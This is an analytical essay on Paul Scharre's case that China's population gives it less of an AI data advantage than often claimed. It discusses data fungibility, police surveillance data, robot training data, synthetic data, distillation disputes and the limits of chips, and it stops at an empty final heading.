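# Paul Scharre's case that China's AI data advantage is overstated

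## The claim that China's population gives it the lead in AI

In the late 2010s, many investors, journalists and security analysts believed that China would lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI) because of its large population. They reasoned that AI systems learn from the records people leave when they shop, pay and travel with their phones, so a country of 1.4 billion people should end up with the best systems. The American defence analyst Paul Scharre rejects this reasoning in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), a book about how AI is changing the balance of power between states. He thinks population is a poor measure of the data developers can use, and that China's most serious weakness is its dependence on foreign computer chips.

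Much of the disagreement comes from confusing having more data with having a data advantage, which means access to data that lets a country or company build better AI systems than its rival can. China may well have more data without being able to build better AI systems with it.

### How AI systems learn from data

Older software follows rules that programmers write in advance. Scharre gives the example of an airliner's autopilot in *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, a 2023 podcast interview for the Council on Foreign Relations. Machine learning, the method behind nearly all recent AI, works from examples instead. To build a face recognition system, developers might collect pairs of photographs, each labeled to show whether both are of the same person. They run the pairs through a model, a very long list of adjustable numbers, which produces a guess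 for each pair. An algorithm then measures the error and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough rounds of this process, called training, the numbers capture patterns that also hold for new photographs.

Training an AI model requires data, an algorithm and compute. Compute means both the computing hardware and the number of calculations it performs, and it limits how large a model can be and how many examples developers can run through it. *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an article in Foreign Affairs, says that training takes trillions or quadrillions of calculations, and that policy discussions often neglect compute because most people take computing power for granted.

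More examples usually make an AI system more accurate. Matt Sheehan, an analyst at MacroPolo, then the Paulson Institute's in-house think tank, explained why in *Much Ado About Data* (2019). No single correlation predicts an outcome reliably, but a system that examines millions or billions of examples can combine many weak correlations and become much more accurate. Scharre does not dispute this.

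### "China is the new Saudi Arabia"

In May 2017, The Economist ranked data above oil as the world's most valuable resource, a claim that Harvard's Belfer Center later cited in a paper on the geopolitics of information. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and former president of Google China who runs the Beijing investment firm Sinovation Ventures, applied the comparison to China. On 16 September 2018 he told a forum there that if data were the petroleum of the AI era, China would be its Saudi Arabia, as Gao and Wu (2018) reported in *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*. His book *AI Superpowers*, published the same month, makes the same comparison.

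The slogan rested on Lee's argument that AI was moving from an "Age of Discovery", which depended on a few brilliant researchers, to an "Age of Implementation". The basic methods were public by then. According to Fortune's review of the book (2018), he thought engineers in the new period need only be competent, and that access to vast quantities of data matters most. If two firms use the same published method, the one with more training examples should get the better product. *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race* (2018) reports that at a Fortune conference that November, Lee put China's population first among its advantages in the race to implement AI. In a talk at NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school, he predicted that China could move ahead of the United States in business AI in as few as two years.

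Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who writes on great-power rivalry, brought the case to a national security audience in late 2019 with *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, an essay in The National Interest. It is probably the fullest short statement of the claim, and it relies on more than population size. Tencent's WeChat Pay had 900 million users in China, while Apple Pay had 22 million in the United States, and Chinese consumers spent $50 through their phones for every dollar that Americans did. Each purchase added to a detailed record of behaviour that AI systems could use to judge a customer's creditworthiness or interests. The Communist Party had given the country's four leading face recognition companies access to a database with photographs of more than 1.4 billion citizens, and Chinese teams had taken the top five places in an international face recognition competition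 the year before. Allison also cited China's cheap labour for the tedious cleaning of data sets, and its public attitudes to privacy, since Chinese people willing to share personal data outnumbered the unwilling by five to one while Americans split evenly.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Allison repeats an unnamed venture capitalist's estimate that Chinese face recognition firms had a million times more images than American ones, which is best read as "vastly more". At that ratio, if an American firm held only a million photographs, its Chinese competitor would have a trillion, or about 700 for every person in China.

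People who repeat the oil line tend to forget that Allison's conclusion was conditional. He wrote that China had the advantage to the extent that the coming decade was one of implementation, because implementation depends most on the quantity of good data. If the biggest advances came from research breakthroughs instead, the United States would have the advantage. He also expected the United States to keep its lead in advanced semiconductors for another decade, but gave this little weight because, he wrote, "brainpower matters more than computing power" in AI.

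The claim was reasonable for the AI of 2018 and 2019. The products that made money or alarmed people were face recognition, shopping recommendations, speech recognition and mobile payments, and each was trained on records of the activity it served. A payment app with more customers collected more payment histories, which helped it assess borrowers better and attract still more customers, so a huge home market directly improved the product. Sheehan, though a sceptic, agreed that Chinese companies had data on more of their users' lives than American ones did, because bike rides, restaurant meals and appointments all went through the phone. Chinese city governments were also giving companies such as Alibaba access to data from public spaces, while San Francisco was banning face recognition. Chips hardly seemed a constraint, as the broad American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China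 came only in October 2022.

### The argument in three premises

The following is a reconstruction of the premises needed to conclude that China's population will make it the leader in AI. Neither Lee nor Allison sets the argument out in numbered steps.

1. More people means more data for a country's AI developers.
2. Data gathered for one use improves AI in general.
3. Real-world data is what most limits AI progress.

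Premise 1, the one people usually state, is less obvious than it sounds because it concerns the data that developers can obtain and train on. A country with more citizens, or even more data overall, does not necessarily have more data that developers can use.

People often assume premise 2 when they compare data to oil. Oil is fungible, meaning that one barrel can replace another of the same grade, whether it ends up in a tractor or a tank. If data were fungible too, a large stock of it would strengthen a country in every use of AI. Allison's best evidence does not need this premise, since payment records improve credit scoring and photographs of faces improve face recognition. But he needs it, or something like it, to infer from a string of strong Chinese products that China will have AI supremacy across the economy and the armed forces. Someone who gives up premise 2 can still hold the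 more modest view that China will do best wherever the useful data is about Chinese people.

Premise 3 holds that data is the binding constraint, meaning that a shortage of data currently limits results and more of the other inputs would help little. Lee in effect argues for this premise when he talks of an age of implementation. Whether it holds depends partly on whether the marginal returns to data rise or fall, which Daniel Gross, an economist at Duke University, lists as an open question in his published response, *Comment on Scharre*. If each additional batch of examples improves a system less than the last, a country that already has plenty gains little from having even more.

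The argument depends on all three premises, so a critic can defeat it by refuting any one of them. But the modest view above does not depend on premise 2.

### Scharre's position

Scharre led a reconnaissance team in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and served several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to *The AI Battlefield* (2023), a profile by his old university, WashU. He then worked on policy for emerging weapons in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and is now executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. He told Matt Berg of Politico (2023) that his interest in military robots began in Iraq in 2007, when he watched a small ground robot defuse a roadside bomb.

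*Four Battlegrounds* starts from a version of the oil comparison. Scharre told the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, that industrialisation had made coal, steel and then oil into measures of national power, and that he wanted to know what would take their place in an age of AI. His answer is data, compute, talent and institutions. He leaves out algorithms, the other technical ingredient of machine learning, because they are very hard to keep from rivals, so a lasting technical edge has to come from data or hardware. Talent means researchers and engineers, who are scarce everywhere, and institutions are the organisations that turn the other inputs into something useful. To show why institutions matter, Scharre often cites naval aviation between the world wars, when Britain had the same aircraft technology as the United States and Japan but fell behind because of squabbles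 inside its own military.

Scharre counts data as one of only two technical inputs in which a country can hope to hold an edge, and CNAS's summary of his book likens it to coal or oil, adding that it has to be collected and refined. But he does not think China's population gives it the lead. When his Council on Foreign Relations interviewer asked whether China was destined to win because it had more people and fewer worries about privacy, he answered that this seems as if it should be true but is "not a great way to think about data advantage." Against premise 1, he argues that companies' users matter more than a country's inhabitants, and against premise 2, that data is not fungible. Still, he said in the same interview that China was catching up rapidly and might, on many measures, overtake the United States within a decade.

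He makes the case in the book's discussion of data, in the 2023 interview, and in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his chapter in the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*. Agrawal, Gans and colleagues note in the volume's introduction that the chapter is a transcript of his remarks at a conference in Toronto in September 2024.

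Reviewers of Scharre's book differ on what it says about data. In *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (2023), Divya Siddarth, who directs the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, takes his point to be that quality counts for more than quantity and that Beijing restricts data collection by companies more tightly than Washington does. Anthony King, a professor of war studies, reads the book as a warning. He writes in *AI At War* (2023) that a fear of America losing the "data race" drives the whole book, and he lists among its points that China, with 900 million internet users, has far more data. The two readings are easier to reconcile if Scharre accepts that China has more data but denies that this determines who builds the better systems. Some tension probably remains, because Siddarth also reports that he worries China can use far more data than the West can. He may mean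 the Chinese state, since he distinguishes its freedom to collect data from what Chinese companies are allowed to do.

Scharre also writes that the relative value of the four inputs could shift as AI evolves, helping some countries and hurting others (quoted in Carchidi 2023, *The Middle East's Four Battlegrounds*). Carchidi thinks Scharre hedges too much here, but the hedge seems right for the data question, since premise 3 could hold for one generation of AI systems but not the next.

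### Earlier sceptics

Most of these doubts were in print well before 2023. Sheehan's MacroPolo report appeared in July 2019, when the comparison of data to oil was so familiar that the South China Morning Post opened its story on the report by calling China "the new Opec". Sheehan proposed that data is more like labour than oil, because the skills and mobility of a country's workers matter as much to its economy as their number. He compared the two countries on five dimensions: quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access. He found China ahead on depth and on access to data from public spaces, and the United States ahead on quality and diversity. On quantity, he found the usual assumption about population misleading. He described his assessment as relatively subjective and invited others to find ways of measuring the five dimensions. At the end he suggested that AI systems able to generate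 their own training data might make real data less valuable and advanced chips more so, which is nearly all of the position Scharre later took.

Jason Matheny reached a similar view as director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. According to a news report on CSET's website, he objected that data is not "a general-purpose resource", which amounts to denying premise 2. CSET's *Messier than Oil* applied the point to weapons, judging that China's stock of commercial data was unlikely to speed up its military AI.

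When Gross commented on Scharre's chapter after the 2024 conference, he wrote that most observers, including some of the participants, still thought China was outcompeting the United States and its allies across the four battlegrounds, and that they often cited the size of its population. Gross was doubtful, because data is "typically domain-specific". China also continues to treat data as a national resource. According to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Taking the Wrong Lesson from China's AI Strategy*, China was the first country to create official markets for data, and its standards allow companies to record data as an asset on their balance sheets. The Hub complains that the United States has begun to copy China's centralised approach to data in the name of AI leadership.

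## Who holds the data, and what it can be used for

### Users and inhabitants

AI developers train on data from a product's users, so Scharre compares companies' user counts instead of national populations. In a 2023 interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, he put Facebook and YouTube at over 2 billion users each worldwide, and WeChat, China's leading messaging and payment app, at 1.2 billion. Even if everyone in China had used WeChat, it would have had only 1.4 billion users, so it needed users abroad to match either American platform. Scharre said Chinese companies other than TikTok had struggled to attract them.

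Users abroad also make a company's data more varied. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, American technology companies benefit from both the volume and the diversity of their data, while Chinese data sets are "largely blind to conditions outside of China". An algorithm trained on them would work less well in other countries.

User counts are also a crude measure, because they leave out how much a company learns about each user. Sheehan judged Chinese companies to be ahead on that. The ranking also depends on the product, since WeChat Pay was far ahead of Apple Pay by Allison's figures. And if the marginal returns to data fall, which Gross does not rule out, the gap between 1.2 billion and 2 billion users may matter as little as the gap between two national populations. Scharre's comparison shows that population is a poor guide to usable data, but it does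 not show that American companies have better data.

### What the state collects and what companies can use

Scharre disputes the common argument that China has a data advantage because it cares less about privacy. He says the Communist Party is free to disregard privacy, but Chinese companies are not. The Party has tightened the rules on consumer data, partly in response to privacy scandals and partly, he thinks, because it does not want anyone else to have the same power to spy. When he said this, the United States had no general federal privacy law restricting companies. Aynne Kokas, a media scholar at the University of Virginia, had described the same gap in a 2022 podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Aynne Kokas on the Intersection Between Surveillance Capitalism and Chinese Sharp Power*. California and Virginia had privacy laws, and sectors such as health had their own rules, but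 no national law covered what people share with games or social media. She called the American consumer system "uniquely exploitative" and said that companies of every nationality took advantage of it.

But Kokas also described how Beijing can make companies hand over their data. A 2017 cybersecurity law requires them to keep critical data on government-run servers, and a 2021 data security law subjects them to audits. When the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in 2021, reportedly before it had satisfied the regulator auditing its data, the government almost immediately had its apps removed from Chinese app stores. *China's Grand Strategy for Global Data Dominance* (Johnson, 2023), a Hoover Institution report, goes further, describing a system in which every company must connect to a national data infrastructure under Party control. Johnson writes that regulators took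 parts of the data held by Didi and other firms into state hands, but he concedes that his Chinese sources are better evidence of the Party's intentions than of what officials have carried out. Neither Kokas nor Johnson was answering Scharre, since Kokas spoke before Scharre's book came out and Johnson is mainly worried about espionage.

Most of this evidence concerns data moving from companies to the state. That matters a great deal for surveillance, but premise 1 is about AI developers, and trip records held by a regulator can improve AI systems only if developers can train on them. So it matters how much of its data the state makes available to developers.

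The Chinese government wants companies to have access to more data. In 2020 the State Council, China's cabinet, named data a "factor of production" alongside land, labour, capital and technology. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the advisory firm Trivium China, said on the Trivium China Podcast in the summer of 2026 that under Chinese economic policy this makes the state responsible for seeing that companies can get data, much as it is responsible for a working market in land. China has official data exchanges and now a trial registry in Shenzhen that records who may use which data. State banks have begun to accept data as collateral. In August 2024, for example, Huaxia Bank lent 1.3 million renminbi, roughly $180,000, to a company in Chongqing after a data exchange had certified the value of its data.

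The results so far look modest. Most of the sellers on the exchanges are state-owned companies, which Schaefer takes as a sign that private firms are not very interested. She also thinks China's security rules are so strict that they hinder its own effort to get data circulating. Still, she sees no comparable effort in Washington, where officials discuss data almost entirely as a security problem. *The Weakest Link*, a paper from the American AI policy group ARI, argues the opposite case independently of Scharre. It counts data among China's significant strengths, along with energy and talent, but warns that reliable information is scarce. China may well end up with a better supply of data for its developers, though more because of policy than because of the size of its population.

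### Faces, tanks and fighter pilots

Scharre considers his objection to premise 2 more important than either of these points. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that data is not fungible. Better data on Chinese faces, he said, does not help a system recognise other faces, and it certainly does not help train an AI fighter pilot.

Training corrects only the errors a model makes on its training examples. A face recognition system trained mostly on Chinese faces becomes good at telling them apart, but training does little to correct its mistakes on faces that are rare in its data. A system that flies a fighter has to learn how to move the controls based on its speed, its altitude and an opponent's position, which it can't learn from any number of face photographs.

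Scharre's wording is probably too strong for the first example. A system trained on one group will often recognise other people too, though less accurately, and developers can improve it by adding more varied photographs. So data collected for one task can be partly useful for another, depending on how similar the two tasks are.

CSET applied similar reasoning to the armed forces in *Messier than Oil*. It recommends comparing countries one application at a time, rather than by how much raw data each produces. The advantage in each application goes to the country that first has the relevant data stored, cleaned, labelled and ready to train an algorithm. Data for military operations has to come from the environment in which the system will work, and CSET saw little ability to transfer commercial data, or models trained on it, to such uses. The education company DeepLearning.AI summarized the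 study in *The Geopolitics of Data*, with the example that data from civilian cars in traffic would not help a self-driving tank on ground full of shell holes. Beijing can requisition commercial data for its armed forces, but this power helps little where they cannot use the data.

CSET's judgement is about military operations, but Gross expects that AI may create more value for armed forces in screening recruits, predicting when equipment will need maintenance and reviewing surveillance video. Companies do similar work, so their data could be more useful for these tasks. The War on the Rocks article likewise treats commercial records of people's friends, employers and finances as valuable for intelligence. Gross leaves open the question of when data has "dual-use value", meaning value for both civilian and military purposes. The answer probably differs from task to task, and a large stock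 of consumer data may help China more with intelligence and logistics than with combat.

### Police video and commercial software

The best evidence that data can serve more than one purpose comes from a study of firms that supply China's police. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) asked whether firms that build face recognition for the police go on to produce more software for ordinary businesses. The article predates *Four Battlegrounds*, but it bears on premise 2 more directly than anything Scharre's critics have written.

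A firm that works for the police gets access to video that is not for sale. A 2018 contract with a police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang called for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm can train an algorithm on such data and then adapt the algorithm for other uses, such as following customers around a shop.

The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms and matched them to a database of nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They counted each firm's new software from the records companies must file with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Nobody outside the firms and the police knows how much data each contract provided, so the economists estimated it from local surveillance cameras, classing a contract as rich in data if the area had more cameras per resident than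 the median when the police awarded the contract.

A police contract also brings money, reputation and political connections, any of which could help a firm write more software. To isolate the effect of the data, Beraja and colleagues used a method called triple differences. They compared each firm's output before and after its first police contract, and because firms won their contracts at different times, they could subtract changes that affected the whole industry in a given half-year. Then they compared firms whose contracts came from areas with many cameras, which supply more data, with firms whose contracts came from areas with few. All of these firms gained a police customer, so if those with more data grew faster, the data is the likely reason.

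Over three years, a data-rich police contract led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-poor one, an increase of 20.2 per cent on what firms had typically produced before their contracts. The standard error implies a range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. Firms with data-rich contracts also wrote about 2.9 more products for government customers, so the commercial work did not come at the expense of the police work. But firms with data-poor contracts also added about 5.8 commercial products over the three years, so most of the growth after a police contract did not come from the additional data.

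Bombardini (2021), in *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, slides on an earlier draft, questioned using cameras per resident to measure how much data a contract provides. She supposed that Harbin has 10.6 million people and 100,000 cameras, while Daqing has 2.9 million people and 50,000 cameras. By this measure, a contract in Daqing provides more data, although Harbin's police film far more people. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman preferred the measure because a denser network captures the same face more often, which makes better training data. In the published article they also tried the absolute number of cameras, and the result held.

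Her other doubt, that police forces that use cameras intensively might choose firms with more potential for growth, is harder to settle. The firms with data-rich contracts were not growing faster beforehand, and controlling for their age, funding and earlier output made little difference. But neither check rules out the possibility that the police saw promise that the records do not show. The study is also limited because it counts software products without measuring what they earned, and because the algorithm that sorted them by type of customer had a median accuracy of only 72 per cent.

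Even so, the main finding is credible, and it slightly weakens the case against premise 2. Data that the police gathered to watch the streets helped firms sell software to shops. But both uses are face recognition, so the data only had to transfer between customers in the same field. Nothing in the study suggests that the video would help with speech recognition, drug discovery or flying an aircraft. Bombardini proposed splitting the sample by how easily firms could share the data between uses, and mentioned medical software as a possible case. That test would have been more relevant to the disagreement between Scharre and those who accept the comparison of data to oil.

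The study poses more of a challenge to Scharre on premise 1, because he treats the state's data and the companies' data as largely separate, and here companies get data from the state. The economists quote the founder of a leading Chinese AI firm, who called government data "the biggest source of data for AI firms like us". Premier Li Keqiang said in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80 per cent of the data in China. Only 1,095 of the 7,837 firms had won any government contract, so most of the industry had no such access. But the worry about China's use of data that Siddarth attributes to Scharre looks justified in face recognition.

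### Where China may still lead

Scharre's argument is consistent with China leading in the fields where it gathers the most relevant data, so it does not imply that data gives China no advantage.

Scharre said in 2023 that China had half of the world's one billion surveillance cameras and was combining face, gait and voice recognition with location data from phones. He also said that 80 countries had bought Chinese policing and surveillance technology. His point about faces suggests that these systems would work less well abroad at first, but the sellers could train them on local faces if their contracts with foreign customers allowed it.

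Robots may become the more important case. A language model can learn from text already online, but nobody has systematically recorded how to fold a sheet or pick up a bottle. Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) reports that China had opened more than 70 training grounds to help fill this gap by the end of June 2026, with over 40 more planned or under construction. There, human operators in motion-capture suits demonstrate household and factory tasks, and robots repeat them. The government has told every province to pick at least 20 kinds of real-world setting where robots can train. China also shipped 14,400 humanoid robots in 2025, about 80 per cent of the world total, and robots at work can generate more data.

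One centre in Wuhan employs 40 trainers and produces more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, or about 500 per trainer, according to People's Daily Online's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026). The figure is hard to interpret because a "piece" could be a few seconds of movement or a complete task. Volume may not be the main problem. Li (2026), in *Chinese robotics firms race to roll out components and data systems*, reports from a similar centre in Beijing that motion capture alone is not enough, because robots also need a better sense of touch and of three-dimensional space.

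All three reports come from Chinese state media, which have an incentive to present the programme as a success, and none compares the data with what American robot makers collect. A Chinese lead in robot data is therefore plausible but unproven.

If China has such a lead, its population explains little of it. The data comes from paid operators, robots and the factories that let them in, and a smaller country with enough money and industry could collect it the same way. The economics of the training grounds also support Scharre on premise 2. Zhang Haiwei, founder of a Hangzhou robot company, told Xinhua that developing a single application used to cost tens of millions of yuan in training data alone. Companies would hardly have paid that much for each new task if data from the previous one had worked just as well.

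## Web text and synthetic data as substitutes for population data

Robot makers pay people to demonstrate tasks because too few recordings of such work exist. Premise 3 is that AI in general is in a similar position, so progress depends on how much real-world data developers can record. But developers may not need more recordings if they can use text that is already public or make synthetic data, which is training data generated by a simulation or an AI model.

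Scharre has been cautious about synthetic data. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), he asked whether a shortage of data might slow the growth of the largest models. Text data sets were doubling in size about every 16 months while training compute doubled every seven, and he cited an estimate that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. He still thought a hard limit unlikely, because companies could turn to video, audio, sensors and their own private records. He added that AI-generated data might "in theory" supplement these sources.

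In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Scharre said that makers of self-driving cars can collect a great deal of driving data and then extend it with simulations. He thought AI suited such tasks because developers have good data, or can create it, and have a clear measure of success, such as avoiding accidents. CSET had earlier judged, independently of Scharre, that some new methods might make large real-world data sets less relevant. *The Geopolitics of Data* mentions synthetic data and few-shot learning, in which a system learns a new task from only a few examples.

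### General-purpose models and shared text

Most AI systems that made money in 2018 did one job each. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from broad data, mostly text, and can then do many tasks. During training, it predicts the next word in a passage, and an algorithm corrects it based on the word that actually follows. Because the text already contains the right answers, nobody has to label it. To predict legal arguments, chemistry lessons and computer code well, a model has to learn a good deal about law, chemistry and programming.

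In ChinaTalk's *Scale's Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, a 2024 interview, Alex Wang said the first phase of training a model uses a download of basically the entire internet. Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which sells training data. After the first phase, developers train the model further on smaller sets of examples, many from experts, to make it useful.

Much of that text is open to developers anywhere, including in China. Common Crawl, a non-profit, publishes an archive of billions of web pages that anyone can download. Baidu, the Chinese search company, trained its chatbot Ernie on English-language material from Wikipedia and Reddit, although China blocks both sites, according to Scott and Iyengar's *What the ChatGPT Moment Means for U.S.-China Tech Competition* (2023). Scharre told them that Chinese companies would find it hard to use generative AI without breaking censorship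 rules, but those rules limit what a chatbot may say and did not stop Baidu from obtaining the text.

China's share of the world's text is smaller than its share of the world's population. HotAir's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025) cites the smaller amount of information available in Chinese as one cause of China's data quality problems. About a fifth of the world's internet users live in China, but only around 5 per cent of the pages in Common Crawl are in Chinese, against more than 40 per cent in English. One likely reason is that Chinese people do much of their writing inside apps such as WeChat, where web crawlers cannot collect it.

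The shortage may not matter much. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Wang for ChinaTalk, said that less than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's training data was in Mandarin, yet the model was 98 per cent as capable in Mandarin as in English. He gave no source, and the second figure is surely not meant literally, but it is easy to confirm that chatbots trained mostly on English can reason and write well in Chinese. Schneider added that this was why the heads of Chinese labs seemed untroubled by the dominance of English.

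Scharre claims that data is not fungible, but text comes fairly close. The same web pages improve a model's translation, programming and medical answers, and some of what the model learns in one language carries over to another. So premise 2 is more plausible for text than for photographs of faces. This adds little support to the argument from population, however, because both countries have most of the text that improves so many abilities.

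Private text is the main exception, because a larger population produces more of it. Tencent holds a vast amount that no American developer can collect. Google and Meta also hold private text, from users in many more countries. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of this text they train on.

### Simulation and self-play

Wang said in 2024 that developers had already used almost all public text. In some fields, they can train models without any human records.

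In 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games. It began with random numbers in its model and played against itself. Before each move, it searched possible continuations, using the model to judge the positions. Training then adjusted the model to predict the moves the search had favoured and the winner of the game. A better model made the next search stronger, which produced better games to learn from. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, within hours and played about 44 million training games in all.

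The same approach works for Scharre's example of an AI fighter pilot. In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs fought simulated air battles. The winner, built by Heron Systems, a small American company, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none. The program did not need a large stock of recordings from real dogfights because it trained in simulation, where Heron said it had gained the equivalent of at least 12 years of flying experience.

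Simulation works well for chess and dogfights because the rules of chess are exact and engineers understand how aircraft fly. Even so, the dogfight simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which a pilot in a real battle often does not know. Developers have no comparably reliable simulator of how shoppers, patients or foreign governments behave.

### Rewritten text and checkable problems

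Developers cannot simulate the contents of an encyclopedia, so they usually make synthetic text from real documents. A model rewrites each document, perhaps as questions and answers or in a plainer style. The developers then check the new version against the original for invented facts, filter out poor passages, and add the rest to the training data.

Moonshot, an AI company in Beijing, tested this method while developing its Kimi K2 model in 2025. A model trained ten times on the original text answered 23.8 per cent of a set of short factual questions correctly. A model trained once on each of ten different rewordings scored 28.9 per cent. The rewordings added no facts, so the improvement came from making better use of text Moonshot already had. Wang had predicted a limit of this kind, calling synthetic data "a one-time bump" that might triple a developer's data before it became repetitive.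 His company sold human-made data, so he had an interest in arguing that synthetic data was limited.

Developers can go further in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. The model writes many solutions to the same problem, and a simple program compares each final answer with the correct one or runs the code to see whether it works. Training then makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely and the failed ones less likely. In effect, the model produces worked solutions that no person wrote.

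DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, trained its R1-Zero model this way in January 2025, without giving it human solutions to imitate at this stage. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest for school students rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. DeepSeek still needed problems with known answers and a starting model trained on ordinary text.

Much professional work has no such answer key. Wang gave the example of a financial analyst. A developer can obtain the analyst's spreadsheets, but nobody has written down the reasoning behind them. He thought AI companies would need experts to work with models and record that reasoning. China could have an advantage here because, according to Wang, it produces more high-end science and engineering graduates than any other country. But that would be an advantage in what Scharre calls talent, and it would depend on how many experts China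 trains and keeps, not on how many people use its apps.

### Distillation

Developers can also get training data from a competitor's model. In distillation, they ask a strong model many questions and train a weaker one on its answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a rival's model without permission is disputed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. The company acknowledges that distillation is a legitimate technique, but says these labs broke its terms of service and that such copying lets competitors acquire powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost.

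The American government also made this accusation in September, in a joint advisory from three security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. The advisory names six Chinese developers, including Alibaba, and describes distillation as "the core" of their development strategy. The agencies say that DeepSeek used it to train V3 and R1, which was built on V3. At the end of the month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

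China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' claims groundless. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, that a ministry spokesperson said developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused Washington of a double standard. DeepSeek gave a narrower answer in 2025, when it published its R1 research in Nature. It said that V3 had learned from ordinary web pages, some of which happened to contain answers written by OpenAI's models.

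Both sides could be right about distillation as a technique and still disagree about permission. It is harder to say how much Chinese developers depend on it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not measure its role in China's AI sector as a whole. The agencies cite billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reportedly trained on about 13 trillion, so even 10 billion would be less than a thousandth of that. Distilled answers therefore cannot have replaced web text, though they could matter a great deal later in training, when a modest number of excellent examples has a large effect.

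If the accusations are true, they count against the argument that China's large population gives it an AI data advantage. Chinese developers would have had little reason to go to such trouble to get answers from American models if data from 1.4 billion people had given them the same abilities. But distillation also makes it harder for American companies to keep any advantage they gain from better data.

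### Training models on their own output

Distillation passes on abilities from a stronger model to a weaker one, but models trained mainly on the output of others no better than themselves can get worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in Nature in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Each data set missed some of the rarer words and facts, so the next model could not learn them, and mistakes built up. By the ninth round, a prompt about medieval architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the damage was minor.

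Developers normally keep their old data, as Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected the same year. They trained successive models on short children's stories. The errors grew when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed roughly level when the researchers added it to the existing data. They also proved a similar result for linear regression, a simple method that fits a straight line to data. The error after *n* rounds is *n* times the first round's error if the data is replaced, but if it accumulates, each round adds less and the total cannot exceed 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., or about 1.64 times the first error.

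OpenAI's models generated the original stories in that language experiment. The results therefore show that keeping the original data prevents the decline, but they are weaker evidence on whether a person has to have written it.

Larger experiments suggest that mixing synthetic and real text works better than using real text alone. In 2025 Feiyang Kang and colleagues at Meta and Virginia Tech trained more than 1,000 language models on different combinations. Training on about one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text could be five to ten times faster than training on web text alone at reaching the same accuracy in predicting text, at least when the total amount of data was large. Rephrased text by itself brought no such gain, and textbook-style synthetic text by itself did worse. Developers still need real data, but they can get much more out of the web text that the United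 States and China already have.

### Nuclear crises

Some military uses have hardly any real data to mix with synthetic data. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre argued against relying on AI to judge whether a nuclear attack is under way. He said that nobody knows what the training data for a surprise attack should look like, and that AI systems often do badly in situations unlike those they trained on.

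His interviewer suggested that war games might be the best available substitute, but thought they could not replace examples of real nuclear exchanges. Scharre did not address war games, but his other objection applies to them too. Engineers can test a self-driving car on the road, but they have no good way to check whether an AI system's estimate of the chance of an attack is accurate. Running more simulated crises would only repeat their designers' guesses about how leaders behave.

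Scharre also described VRYAN, a Soviet computer system of the 1980s meant to predict an American surprise attack. It used signs such as the stocks in blood banks and the locations of American leaders. KGB officers had an incentive to file reports whether or not they had found anything, so the system filled up with bad data. This limit on synthetic data does not support the claim that China has a data advantage, because a large population does not produce records of nuclear war either.

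### Who benefits from synthetic data

Public text and synthetic data together undermine much of premise 3. Developers still depend on human writing, but they draw mostly on a shared stock that the most populous country does not own. Data about a particular population remains valuable mainly for products that serve that population.

None of this gives the United States a data advantage of its own. DeepSeek and Moonshot used the methods described above as early as 2025. Kang and colleagues also found that a fairly small model can rephrase text about as usefully as a much larger one, so a developer does not need the best model to start.

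Generating synthetic data takes compute. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate AlphaZero's games. For AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that taught itself the board game Go, Scharre cites an estimate that repeating the work would have cost an outsider about $35 million at public cloud prices, though Google's own costs were probably between $3 million and $10 million. Writing synthetic text and attempting millions of mathematics problems also use chips before training on the results begins. A developer with few chips has to divide them between making data and training on it, so relying on synthetic data makes a shortage of chips a bigger problem.

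## Computing power as the tighter limit

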